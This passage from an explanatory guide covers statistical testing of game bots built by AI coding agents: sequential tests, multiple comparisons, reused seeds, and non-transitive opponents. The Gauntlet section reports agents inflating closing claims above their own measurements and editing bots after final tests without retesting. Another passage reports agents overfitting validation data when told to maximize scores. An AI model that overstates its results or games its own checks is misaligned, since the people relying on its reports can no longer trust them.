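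Kaufman objected that a test shouldn't require people to know the answer beforehand. Michel, another contributor to the thread, replied that spending a few hundred games on a huge difference is nothing to worry about, because recognizing small differences efficiently saves more games. That is right for Stockfish, but if an agent's games take ten minutes each and its early edits make large differences, those few hundred games could use up its whole budget.

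When the hypotheses are too far apart, the test is quick but can reject small improvements. A test of 50% against 60% passes an edit with a true win rate of 52% only about 15% of the time, though such an edit would be well worth having in an arena that plays 1,000 games a round.

The average length of a test is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the hypotheses. Testing 50% against 52% instead of 55% therefore takes about six times as many games, or 3,300 on average if either hypothesis is true. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests testing 0 against 10 Elo points for engines outside the top 200. Without draws, that test takes about 6,400 games on average, so agents whose games are slow will have to look for larger gains.

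### What to fix before the first game

The agent should first choose the smallest gain worth having, since that sets the second hypothesis. This threshold depends on the arena and on the edit's drawbacks. A gain of two percentage points is valuable over a 1,000-game round, but it may not justify a complicated feature that makes the bot harder to maintain.

The next step is to set the error rates, which don't have to be equal. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, gives a worked example with limits of −2.25 and 2.89, which correspond to a 5% chance of a false pass and a 10% chance of missing a real gain. Accepting more missed gains lets the test reject poor edits sooner, which suits an agent that has plenty of other ideas to try.

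The test also needs a cap on the number of games, because some tests take a very long time to reach a decision. In *SPRT questions*, Blass cited a Stockfish test that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with a log-likelihood ratio of 0.72. Another contributor to the thread simulated 10,000 tests with the true difference exactly halfway between the hypotheses. They averaged 28,899 games, but the longest took 241,322.

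Blass suggested that accepting the change in the undecided test might have been better. The new version had 856 more wins than losses, which made a regression very unlikely. This argument has some merit, because a test tends to be slowest when the true gain lies between the two hypotheses, and in that range either decision usually does little harm. But the suggestion came after 233,707 games, when everyone knew which version was ahead. The agent should include a rule for undecided tests in its plan.

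The length of the equivalent fixed test is a sensible cap. For 50% against 55%, that is 1,080 games, and the agent could choose between two rules for a test that reaches it:

| Rule at 1,080 games | False passes at a true 50% | Missed gains at a true 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 4.6% | 13% |
| Accept the edit if the log-likelihood ratio is above zero | 7% | 7% |

As with an inconclusive match of fixed length, the first rule is better if most edits fail. It is also better if the edit makes the code more complicated. Otherwise the agent can use the second rule, which in this example means accepting the edit if its win rate at the cap exceeds 52.5%.

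With a much lower cap of 500 games, about 40% of these tests would end undecided, so the rule for undecided tests would determine many of the results. Acher and Jézéquel used hypotheses of −50 and +50 Elo points with a cap of 30 games per pair of engines. Ignoring draws, the test reaches a decision only when one engine leads by 11 wins. An engine that is 50 points stronger would build that lead within 30 games only about one time in six. The stopping rule was still useful for cutting short one-sided pairings, since Acher and Jézéquel wanted ratings and did not have to accept or reject edits.

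An agent should put the whole plan into the match script, including both hypotheses, the limits on the log-likelihood ratio, the cap on games and the rule for an undecided test. The script can save every game but print only the verdict, so the agent never sees a promising score halfway through. If the agent finds a real fault in the set-up, it should discard all the games and start again. Restarting because the score looks bad gives the edit another chance to pass by luck, and the limits don't correct for discarded matches.

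## Testing many edits against the same opponents and seeds

A 5% false-pass rate applies to one test of one edit. An agent working on a bot for a whole tournament may test dozens of edits, and some useless ones will pass even if it runs every match correctly. If the agent also reuses the same seeds, it gradually fits the bot to the particular games in its test.

### Twenty useless edits

An edit that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level. If an agent tests twenty such edits in separate matches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* warns geneticists about the same problem when they compare twenty genes at once.

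| Useless edits tested | Chance of at least one false pass | Average score of the best, 100 games each | Average score of the best, 1,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 92% | 61.2% | 53.6% |

Longer matches don't change the second column, because a 5% test passes 5% of useless edits whatever its length.

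These figures assume that each edit's luck is independent. If all twenty edits play the old version on the same seeds, they share some luck, since the old version may play badly on those maps. The average number of false passes is still one, but false passes tend to occur together. Three edits that pass on the same seeds are therefore weaker evidence than three that pass on different ones.

### Picking the best of several variants

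Agents often try several values for a parameter, such as a penalty, and keep whichever scores best. Suppose twenty variants are all as strong as the old version, and each plays it 100 times. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points, and the highest of twenty independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best variant will score about 59% on average, which is enough to pass a significance test at the 5% level. It will score 60% or more in 44% of such searches, while a single variant would do so only 3% of the time.

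For N variants, a good approximation to the number of standard errors is

(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is 0.577 and e is 2.718. For twenty variants it gives 1.90. *VST* (2026), which covers AI agents that search for trading strategies, applies the formula to the best 20 of 852 portfolios. It points out that the result is an upper bound when the candidates resemble one another, as variants of one bot usually do.

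Picking the top scorer can still be the right choice, but its score will be too high. If the variants really differ, and both their true win rates and the errors follow bell curves, then

true lead ≈ measured lead × σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

Here the lead is the top variant's margin over the average variant, σ_true is the standard deviation of the true win rates, and σ_noise is the standard error of each measured win rate. Suppose the true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If twenty variants play 100 games each, the top one will score about 60%, but its true win rate will be about 51.4%. With 1,000 games each, the top one will score about 54.8% and have a true win rate of about 52.9%.

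*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests a formula of this kind on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the loop picked the best rewrite using 16 questions, that rewrite's lead over the others on held-out questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the original 16. The formula predicted this shrinkage fairly well, but was too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrous.

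*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports the same effect for edits to the program through which a language model works. Three accepted edits scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop chose them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In another run, the loop accepted one edit because of an unusually high score, then rejected the next eight candidates because none beat that score. The remedy was to measure each accepted version again before judging the next candidate.

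An agent that compares win rates against an example opponent can make this mistake if it stores the old version's best score. Playing new games directly against the previous version avoids the mistake, because luck in the old version's earlier games doesn't affect the new ones.

Scores don't always drop on retesting. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared two ways of searching for reward functions and tested three finalists from each on fresh seeds. Scores fell by 0.096 to 0.179 for all three finalists from a search guided by earlier scores, but rose by 0.022 to 0.108 for all three from a random search. Selection explains the falls but not the rises, which may have come from different sets of test seeds.

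### What share of passes is real

Suppose one edit in five raises the win rate against the old version to 55%, and the others have no effect. The agent plays 100 games per edit and accepts the edit if it wins at least 55. A helpful edit passes 54% of the time and a useless one 18%. Out of 100 edits, about 11 of the 20 helpful ones pass, along with about 15 of the 80 useless ones, so only about 42% of the accepted edits help.

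The share of passing edits that are real improvements depends on how often edits help, how often the test detects a real gain and how often it passes a useless edit. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* explains this for scientific research. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example in which one hypothesis in ten is true and the significance level is 5%. If the test detects 80% of true effects, 64% of positive results are right, but if it detects only 30%, the figure falls to 40%. Short matches are like the second case because they miss many real gains.

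Assuming that one edit in five helps may be too optimistic for an agent that has already found the easy improvements. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. If one edit in twenty helps, the share of passing edits that are real improvements falls to about 13% in the bot example.

A useless edit that passes does little harm, but a harmful one may also pass. Suppose every edit has a true win rate of 48%. Each passes the 55-win mark about 10% of the time, so an agent that tests twenty will accept about two. Together, those two edits lower the bot's rating by roughly 28 Elo points, but the agent will have recorded each as a gain of at least five percentage points.

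### Fitting the bot to the test

All of this would happen even if every match used a new seed. Reusing seeds adds another problem, because the agent chooses its next edit after seeing earlier results and then tests it on the same games. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this adaptive dependence.

For example, an agent might watch its snake lose on one map and add a rule for that position. With the rule, the snake wins that game, so the score rises. On other maps, the position may never occur, or the rule may make the snake play worse. Even a good fix will look better than it is, because the agent tests it on the same games where it found the fault.

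*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw only each method's error in predicting the scores of six known models. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models are a very small test set, but an agent that tunes a bot on six maps has much the same problem.

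Larger test sets help but can still be overfitted. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 20,000 examples with random labels, so no method could truly predict the labels better than chance. They split the data in half and kept measurements that seemed to predict the labels in both halves. Combining 500 of these measurements gave over 63% accuracy on the half meant to be an independent check.

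Hu and Tang found that the error shrinks as the test set grows. After many rounds on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that gains on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks have mostly carried over to new data. But when the paper's agents could see the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A bot-writing agent that studies replays of its test games has similar access, though its instructions are usually less extreme.

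### The Gauntlet study

*Gauntlet*, the protocol behind Huang and Xiao's results, gives an agent one session to build its bot, with no stated budget or deadline. Huang and Xiao saved every version of each bot and later scored about 5,000 versions, from roughly 140 sessions, on hidden games.

Most of the detailed findings come from the dungeon game, a deterministic roguelike that Huang and Xiao had kept private. Its hidden exam has 80 seeds. In StarCraft II and Civilization, the bots played against built-in AIs. The study shows what happens when agents reuse test games, but it doesn't directly test matches against earlier versions.

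Running the game raised agents' success on the hidden games by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with building a bot without access to the game. But the agents often finished with weak checks. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that agents ended themselves, the final check included no new seed. For seven of nine models, the last check usually ran an unchanged bot, mostly on old seeds. In a deterministic game, rerunning the same bot on an old seed only repeats the earlier result.

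Some agents also edited the bot after their last serious test. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran final checks of 60 to 171 seeds in four sessions, but twice it changed the file afterwards and tried the result on only one seed. In 12 StarCraft II and Civilization sessions, the agent didn't run a fresh full-length test of the finished bot, and in seven of those it never ran the finished file.

Huang and Xiao compared 527 of the agents' measurements during development with the hidden scores and found no overall tendency for the measurements to be too high. When they grouped the measurements by model, effort setting and game, the typical measurement was too high in ten groups and too low in ten. The errors ranged from −24 to +19 points, depending on how hard the agent's own seeds were.

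Ten of the 12 closing claims from sessions with an undisclosed time limit were too high, as were 8 of the 9 from sessions without one. In all six groups with closing claims, the claims were also higher than the agents' own typical measurements. The agents may have quoted their better results, although other explanations are possible.

Huang and Xiao also measured how much an agent could gain by going back to its best earlier version, using a score that rewards both clearing the dungeon and doing so quickly. When they chose and scored the best version on the same seeds, it beat the final version by a median of 0.05. When they chose it on half the seeds and scored it on the other half, the gain fell to 0.01, so most of the apparent gain came from choosing versions that happened to do well on those seeds. But 36 of 100 sessions kept a gain of at least 0.02, so saving old versions is worthwhile.

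Late edits mostly changed which seeds the bot won, rather than how many. By the final third of a session, almost every hidden seed that a new version gained was one an earlier version had won and a later one had lost. A few recovered wins on familiar seeds are therefore poor evidence of progress.

#### What fresh seeds changed

Huang and Xiao tested whether better evidence leads to better bots by pausing roguelike sessions partway through and continuing each one as two copies. One copy kept its validation seeds, and the other received new ones. The agent couldn't tell which copy it was in, both copies had the same time limit, and both finished bots took the same hidden exam.

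| Model | Pairs | Result with fresh seeds | Hidden seeds cleared at the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 completed of 12 begun | +12.4 points (95% interval +4.6 to +20.1) | 37.6 of 80 on average |
| Opus 5 | 12 | No clear effect: +0.01 on the speed-weighted score | Median of 80 of 80 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | No clear effect: 95% interval −8.5 to +2.5 points | 1 to 37 of 80 |

Fresh seeds won all nine completed Fable 5 pairs, which would happen only about once in 500 tries if fresh seeds made no difference. The three unfinished pairs weaken this evidence, because nine wins in twelve would not be very surprising if all three had gone the other way.

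Huang and Xiao suggest that fresh seeds help when the bot has room to improve and the agent uses the checks. Most of the Opus 5 bots already cleared every hidden seed. The Sonnet 5 bots had plenty of room to improve, but three of the eight copies in each group never ran the validation tool. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

Hu and Tang found no such benefit in a smaller trial, where drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain. They tried this in only one setting, with three runs. The case for using fresh seeds to measure a bot is much stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

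### Fresh seeds and a second match

In a match against the previous version, fresh seeds add almost no computing time, because the agent has to play the games anyway. Against an example opponent they add more, because the agent can't reuse the old version's stored results and has to run both versions on the new seeds.

The agent should keep a fixed set of development seeds for finding and reproducing faults, and have the match script draw new seeds for the final test. If the agent studies a lost game from that test and edits the bot in response, that game's seed should move to the development set. Telling the agent in advance about the hidden test also helps. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one paragraph disclosing a held-out set was enough to stop agents from memorizing answers, although their programs still differed in how well they generalized.

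Fresh seeds don't correct for the number of edits tried. For that, the agent can run a second match with only the edits that passed the first. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, give a formula for the effect of repeating a test. If R is the number of good edits per useless one, then after two passes

share that is real = R × power² / (R × power² + α²)

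where power is the chance that a good edit passes one match and α is the chance that a useless one does. In the example, R is 0.25. The table compares several rules, with new seeds in every match.

| Rule | Good edits that pass | Useless edits that pass | Share of passes that are real | Average games per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 wins in 100 | 54% | 18% | 42% | 100 |
| 59 wins in 100 | 24% | 4% | 58% | 100 |
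| 55 wins in 100, twice | 29% | 3% | 68% | 126 |
| 5% test over 620 games | 80% | 5% | 80% | 620 |
| 55 wins in 100, then the 620-game test | 43% | 0.9% | 92% | 259 |

Two short matches are better than one short match with a higher pass mark because they accept more of the good edits and fewer of the useless ones. The last rule gives the most trustworthy passes and takes less than half as much simulation as giving every edit a long match. It misses more than half of the good edits, but that is usually acceptable for an agent with many ideas.

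An edit also has to pass the second match to be accepted. If the agent instead reruns a failed 100-game match up to two more times and accepts the edit if any run passes, only about 33% of the edits it accepts will be real improvements.

After trying twenty variants, the agent should choose one before the second match and use that match's score to estimate the gain. If it instead retests three finalists and picks the best, the winner's score will again be somewhat too high. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* acknowledges this bias in its own finalists' scores.

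### Stricter pass marks and a log of attempts

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For twenty edits, the 5% level becomes 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%. As *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* warns, the stricter level also misses more real gains. An edit would need 65 wins in a 100-game match to pass, and one with a true win rate of 55% would get them only about 3% of the time. To detect that edit 80% of the time, the agent would need about 1,330 games, compared with 620 at the 5% level.

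Sun and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment where a language model made up to eight changes per round to a classification program. After 200 rounds, they checked the results on held-out data. The table covers 30 runs with a reused test set of 2,000 examples. REUSE, their own method, tells the language model only which change, if any, the method has accepted.

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False passes in all 30 runs | Final improvement |
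|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round, if better at all | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| 5% test for each change | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

The loosest rule produced by far the most false passes, yet its final programs were as good as those from REUSE. Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tried beat keeping whatever scored better. False passes may therefore harm an agent's notes more than its bot. I would not assume this holds when matches are short and most edits are harmful, because a loose rule can then make the bot steadily worse.

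Any correction for testing many edits requires a complete count of attempts, so the agent should log every variant it tests, including failures, abandoned matches and restarts, with the seeds and scores. In CodeClash it has to keep this log in its codebase. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials of various kinds and judged trading strategies by their daily return relative to its variability. With that many trials, the best of a set of worthless strategies would be expected to score 0.26, and every strategy in the study scored well below that. A reader who saw only the best strategy would have compared its score with zero instead of 0.26.

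The agent can also use the log to see what share of edits survive a second match, which gives it a rough idea of how often its edits help. Deciding how many edits to count takes some judgement, because ten nearly identical penalties offer fewer chances for a lucky result than ten unrelated edits, but counting them all is the cautious choice.

### When the maps run out

Some games have a fixed set of maps and no random events, so the agent can't generate fresh tests. The simplest solution is to set some maps aside and use them once, at the end. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions of their instructions on 64 questions they hadn't used for selection. This took a tenth of the evaluations in a 16-question run and removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

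If the agent needs to consult the reserved maps more often, a script can limit what it learns from them. *Thresholdout*, the method of Dwork and colleagues, would work like this:

1. The agent measures a version on its development maps, which it can use freely.
2. The script measures the same version on the reserved maps.
3. If the two win rates are close, the script reports only the development figure. It adds a little random noise to the cutoff for "close".
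4. If they are far apart, the script reports the reserved figure with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

When that budget is used up, the script stops returning results. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. But that took 10,000 reserved examples and a cutoff of 4 points, and the mathematical guarantee would need even more data, so ten or twenty maps are far too few.

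*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. In one version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries. Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random answers and combining those that scored well, which produced impressive but meaningless scores. The same attack barely changed the scores under the Ladder rule. On 1,785 entries from a real competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard gave nearly the same rankings.

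The Ladder keeps the published best score accurate, but it doesn't ensure that each accepted edit is a real improvement. With a margin of one standard error, about one useless edit in six would pass, even on fresh games.

REUSE does protect each step, at a price that rises quickly. With one edit per round and an overall error rate of α, the significance level in round t, after p accepted edits, is

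α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p))

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. In round 20, after three acceptances, a 5% overall rate leaves about 6 in a billion for the next edit. Over 1,000 independent games without draws, the new version would have to score about 59%. With fresh games for each of twenty edits, the Bonferroni correction would require only 54.4%, so an agent that can generate new maps should do that instead.

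## When beating the previous version does not mean beating others

A long match on fresh seeds can establish that the new version is stronger than the old one head to head, but not how it will do against other opponents.

Suppose an agent is working on a bot for a strategy game and moves some of the bot's spending from defence to growth. The old version rarely attacks early, so the new one outgrows it and wins 60% of their games. Opponents A and B also attack late, but C attacks early. (All figures in this example are invented.)

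| Opponent | Old version's win rate | New version's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 25% |
| Average if all three are equally common | 53.3% | 50% |
| Average if C is a tenth of the field | 54.5% | 58.8% |

Whether the agent should keep this edit depends on how common C is. If C's share of the field is c, and A and B split the rest equally, the edit changes the average win rate by 7.5 − 32.5c percentage points, which is an increase only if C makes up less than about 23% of the field. Playing more games against the old version can't show whether the edit helps against the field, because the new version wins 60% of those games whatever c is.

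The edit's value also depends on how the arena scores games. If 1,000 games decide each round, both versions win nearly every round against A. The edit turns an even contest into an almost certain win against B and a certain loss against C, so the break-even share of C rises from 23% to a third. In CodeClash the bot faces a single opponent, so the edit would change almost nothing if that opponent resembled A, win nearly every round if it resembled B, and lose every round if it resembled C.

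### When leads add up

Elo ratings let us state exactly when a win over the previous version carries over to other opponents. Let L(a, b), bot a's *lead* over bot b, be the Elo difference that corresponds to a's win rate against b.

The new version scores 70% against A, 55% against B and 25% against C. If ratings alone determined results, rating leads would add up, so the new version, which leads the old one by 70 points, would score 69% against A and 60% against both B and C.

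Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that ratings can reproduce a whole table of win rates only if the leads around every loop of three bots sum to zero. For the two versions and an opponent k, that sum is

loop sum = L(new, old) + L(old, k) + L(k, new)

L(k, new) is just L(new, k) with the sign reversed, so rearranging gives

L(new, k) − L(old, k) = L(new, old) − loop sum

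The left-hand side is the edit's gain against k, so the new version does better than the old one against k exactly when its lead over the old version is larger than the loop sum.

| Opponent | Lead over the old version | Loop sum | Gain against this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −6 | +77 |
| B | 70 | +36 | +35 |
| C | 70 | +261 | −191 |

Rounding explains the occasional one-point discrepancy. The win over the previous version carries over fully against A and by half against B, but the loop sum outweighs it against C.

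An edit that never changes a result has a lead of zero and a loop sum of zero with every opponent. Small edits therefore tend to have small loop sums, but their leads are small too, so a small edit isn't necessarily safe.

A win over the previous version can fail to carry over to other opponents even when no three bots beat one another in a circle. Suppose the new version beats the old one 60% of the time, the old one beats D 60% of the time, and the new one beats D only 55% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the edit has lowered the bot's win rate against D by five percentage points. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are usually like this, with a consistent ranking but win margins that can't be added together to predict other matchups. An agent that only looks for circles will miss these losses. They matter a lot if the arena averages win rates, but hardly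 at all if the winner of each round is whoever wins the most of 1,000 games, since a bot that wins 55% of games will almost always win the round.

The same distinction determines how the last version in a chain of wins compares with the original. Suppose an agent accepts ten edits in a row, each with a true win rate of 55% against the version before it. If the leads add up, the last version is 349 Elo points ahead of the original and beats it 88% of the time. If the order is consistent but the leads don't add up, the last version still beats the original, but by an unknown margin. If the results are non-transitive, the last version may lose to the original.

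Playing the last version against the original tests this directly. If it scores well below 88%, some edits may have passed by luck, or beating one version may not carry over to beating earlier ones. To find out which, the agent can replay each version against the one before it on fresh seeds. If every version still wins by about as much as before, luck isn't the explanation. A score of 88% is reassuring only about the bot's own earlier versions, because opponents like C played in none of these matches.

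### Ratings and cycles in a table of results

Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to split any table of leads into a part that ratings explain and a *cyclic* part that they don't. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that each table has only one such split. A bot's rating is its average lead over all the bots in the table, counting zero for itself.

For a table with only the new version, the old version and C, the ratings are −40, −23 and +64.

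| Pairing | Measured lead | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New over old | +70 | −17 | +87 |
| Old over C | 0 | −87 | +87 |
| C over new | +191 | +104 | +87 |

The new version beats the old one but is rated 17 points lower. Its win comes entirely from the cyclic part, which is the same size in each pairing with only three bots.

Larger tables leave more room for cycles. Ten bots have 45 pairings, but ten ratings give only nine independent differences, so the other 36 dimensions of the table are cyclic. The cyclic components may all be close to zero, but they don't have to be.

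A bot's rating also depends on which opponents are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that extra copies of a bot inflate the rating of any bot that beats it. In this example, a second copy of the old version puts the new version 5 points ahead, and ten copies put it 49 points ahead. Rating a bot against its own past versions can have a similar effect, because those versions are so alike. Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which gives copies no extra weight. However, it weights opponents by how hard they are to beat as a group, and those weights may be quite different from how common each opponent is in the field.

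They also give a real case similar to the invented one. A variant of the Go program AlphaGo that used a network to judge positions won 70% of its games against a variant that used a network to suggest moves. But the move-suggesting variant beat Zen, an unrelated Go program, every time, while the position-judging variant won only 40% of its games against Zen. A developer who switched to the position-judging variant because of that 70% win rate would have gone from always beating Zen to usually losing to it.

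Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs, including these three, predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended system that gives each program two more numbers, to capture cycles, predicted all three correctly. But it needs results against Zen, and an agent that has only played its own versions has none.

### Cycles are widest among middling bots

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the strategies in most games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The worst strategies lose to nearly all others, the best beat nearly all others, and many in between beat one another in circles.

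Part of their case is a proof that long cycles exist. If two players can exchange n bits of information through their moves while either can still win or lose, someone could write roughly 2ⁿ bots that each announce a different number through their moves. Each bot then looks up its opponent's number in a table to decide whether to win or lose on purpose. The table can be written so that all the bots form one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such bots, and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Since nobody would enter a bot like this in a competition, the proof doesn't show that an agent will run into cycles.

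Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments are more relevant. For most of the nine real games they studied, they generated roughly 1,000 players from two standard search algorithms with different settings and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. In all of the games, cycling was greatest among players of middling strength. This sampling may not cover every level of strength evenly, which could exaggerate the amount of cycling in the middle. But *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in over 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform, so it isn't just a product of artificial players.

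A second experiment comes close to testing the rule "accept whatever beats the previous version". It began with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a player that beat the group on average. With small groups, the process kept cycling among players in every real game tested. Above a certain group size, it almost always reached the strongest player. In an artificial game where ratings fully determine each player's chances of winning, a group of one was enough to reach the strongest player.

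The experiment was deliberately pessimistic because it always chose the weakest player that qualified. An agent that accepts any edit with a narrow win is somewhat similar, but it is trying to make the bot stronger. The result shows that the rule can fail in ordinary games, but not how often it would.

This suggests that an agent's rewrite will probably help against everybody if it turns a hopeless bot into a decent one. The next edits are riskier, because a decent bot has many rivals of similar strength and different styles. Most bots that agents write probably spend much of their development at this middle level. Wins over the previous version should become more trustworthy again as the bot approaches the best possible play, although the Go programs described below are an important exception.

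### Core War programs that evolved against their predecessors

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of progress carries over in Core War, which is also a CodeClash arena. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write and modify Core War programs. A search procedure ran the programs and kept the best one of each behavioural type to avoid converging on a single approach too soon.

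Researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 steps per search. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The first figure counts a human program as beaten or tied if any of the hundreds of evolved programs managed it, whereas a competitor usually has to enter a single bot. The second figure is therefore the better guide to what happens when an agent keeps tuning a bot against one fixed opponent.

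The next experiment used changing opponents instead of a fixed one. Each of 96 runs began with a different human program. The search looked for a program that beat this starting program in the first round, and for one that beat previous champions in each later round. Kumar and colleagues varied how many past champions were used as opponents, from only the latest to as many as ten. They measured what share of 317 human programs each champion could beat or tie.

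On average, that share rose over the rounds at every setting, including the one in which the latest champion was the only opponent. This is good evidence for testing against predecessors, because the champions got better at beating the 317 human programs even though the searches did not optimize for this. A predecessor seems to be a more useful target than a fixed opponent because it changes, so a trick that works on one champion becomes less useful once the next can counter it.

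Several features of the experiment probably helped, and an agent may not have them:

- Every round's search started with the code of all earlier champions, even when only the latest counted as an opponent. A skill that one champion lost could therefore return from an older one.
- The search compared many candidates and took the best, whereas an agent often tries one edit and asks only whether it passed.
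- The rise is an average over 96 runs. An agent has one run, which may go worse than the average.

Using more past champions as opponents did reduce cycling, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these three-champion cycles with ten past champions than with one.

Some of the cycles may have been luck, since each result came from only 20 simulated battles. If three bots are equally strong and chance decides each match, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. Luck affected both settings, so it probably doesn't explain most of the fall. But an agent that looks for cycles among its own versions should play enough games in each pairing to rule out luck.

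When the only opponent was the latest champion, the champions often beat one another in circles but still improved against outsiders. A cycle among a bot's past versions is therefore a sign that its leads over successive versions can't be added together, but it doesn't prove that development has stalled.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate and AlphaStar's league

Developers of programs that learn by playing themselves have had to decide whether each new version must beat the last before replacing it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the strict rule used for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed in 2017. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The margin was intended "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

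If the games are independent, an equally strong network would pass this gate about 2% of the time. A network with a true win rate of 55% would pass a little under half the time, and one at 52% only about 10% of the time. The gate therefore kept out most networks that were no better, but it also rejected many small improvements. Rejecting them did little harm because training continued and the next candidate came just 1,000 steps later.

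AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no gate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. It won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The match shows that a program can become extremely strong without a gate. It doesn't show that the gate was useless, because the score is borderline evidence that AlphaZero was stronger and the two programs differed in other ways.

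An agent should be wary of copying AlphaZero here. Training changes a network in many tiny steps, and later games can correct a bad one, but a single edit to a bot's code can do great damage that will remain unless somebody notices it. The gate also had a narrower purpose than an agent's test, since it was used to choose which network would produce the next batch of training games.

AlphaGo Zero's developers tied its rating scale to established Go programs and to AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, rather than relying on games between versions. Without these outside comparisons, they wrote, the ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

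For StarCraft II, it wasn't enough to check that each new version beat the last. DeepMind's *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the game as having "a vast space of cyclic, non-transitive strategies". A program learning such a game can forget how to beat earlier strategies. Inverse, a news site, quotes DeepMind's example of a rock-paper-scissors player that switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version each time but never improving.

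DeepMind addressed this problem by training AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, in a league of players. The league kept frozen copies of past players, and the main players trained against all of them as well as themselves (KDnuggets, *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players*, 2019). Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in either the main players or the whole league. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players, according to DeepMind (2019).

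An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed results among 888 league players and found that many specialised exploiters formed their own group, while the main players were generally stronger than the exploiters that targeted the whole league. Testing only against past versions would not have provided opponents like these exploiters.

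A coding agent can also cause forgetting by deleting defensive code to make the bot faster. If the old version never uses the attack that code was meant to stop, the deletion will look like a pure gain.

### Strong Go programs that lose to a weak one

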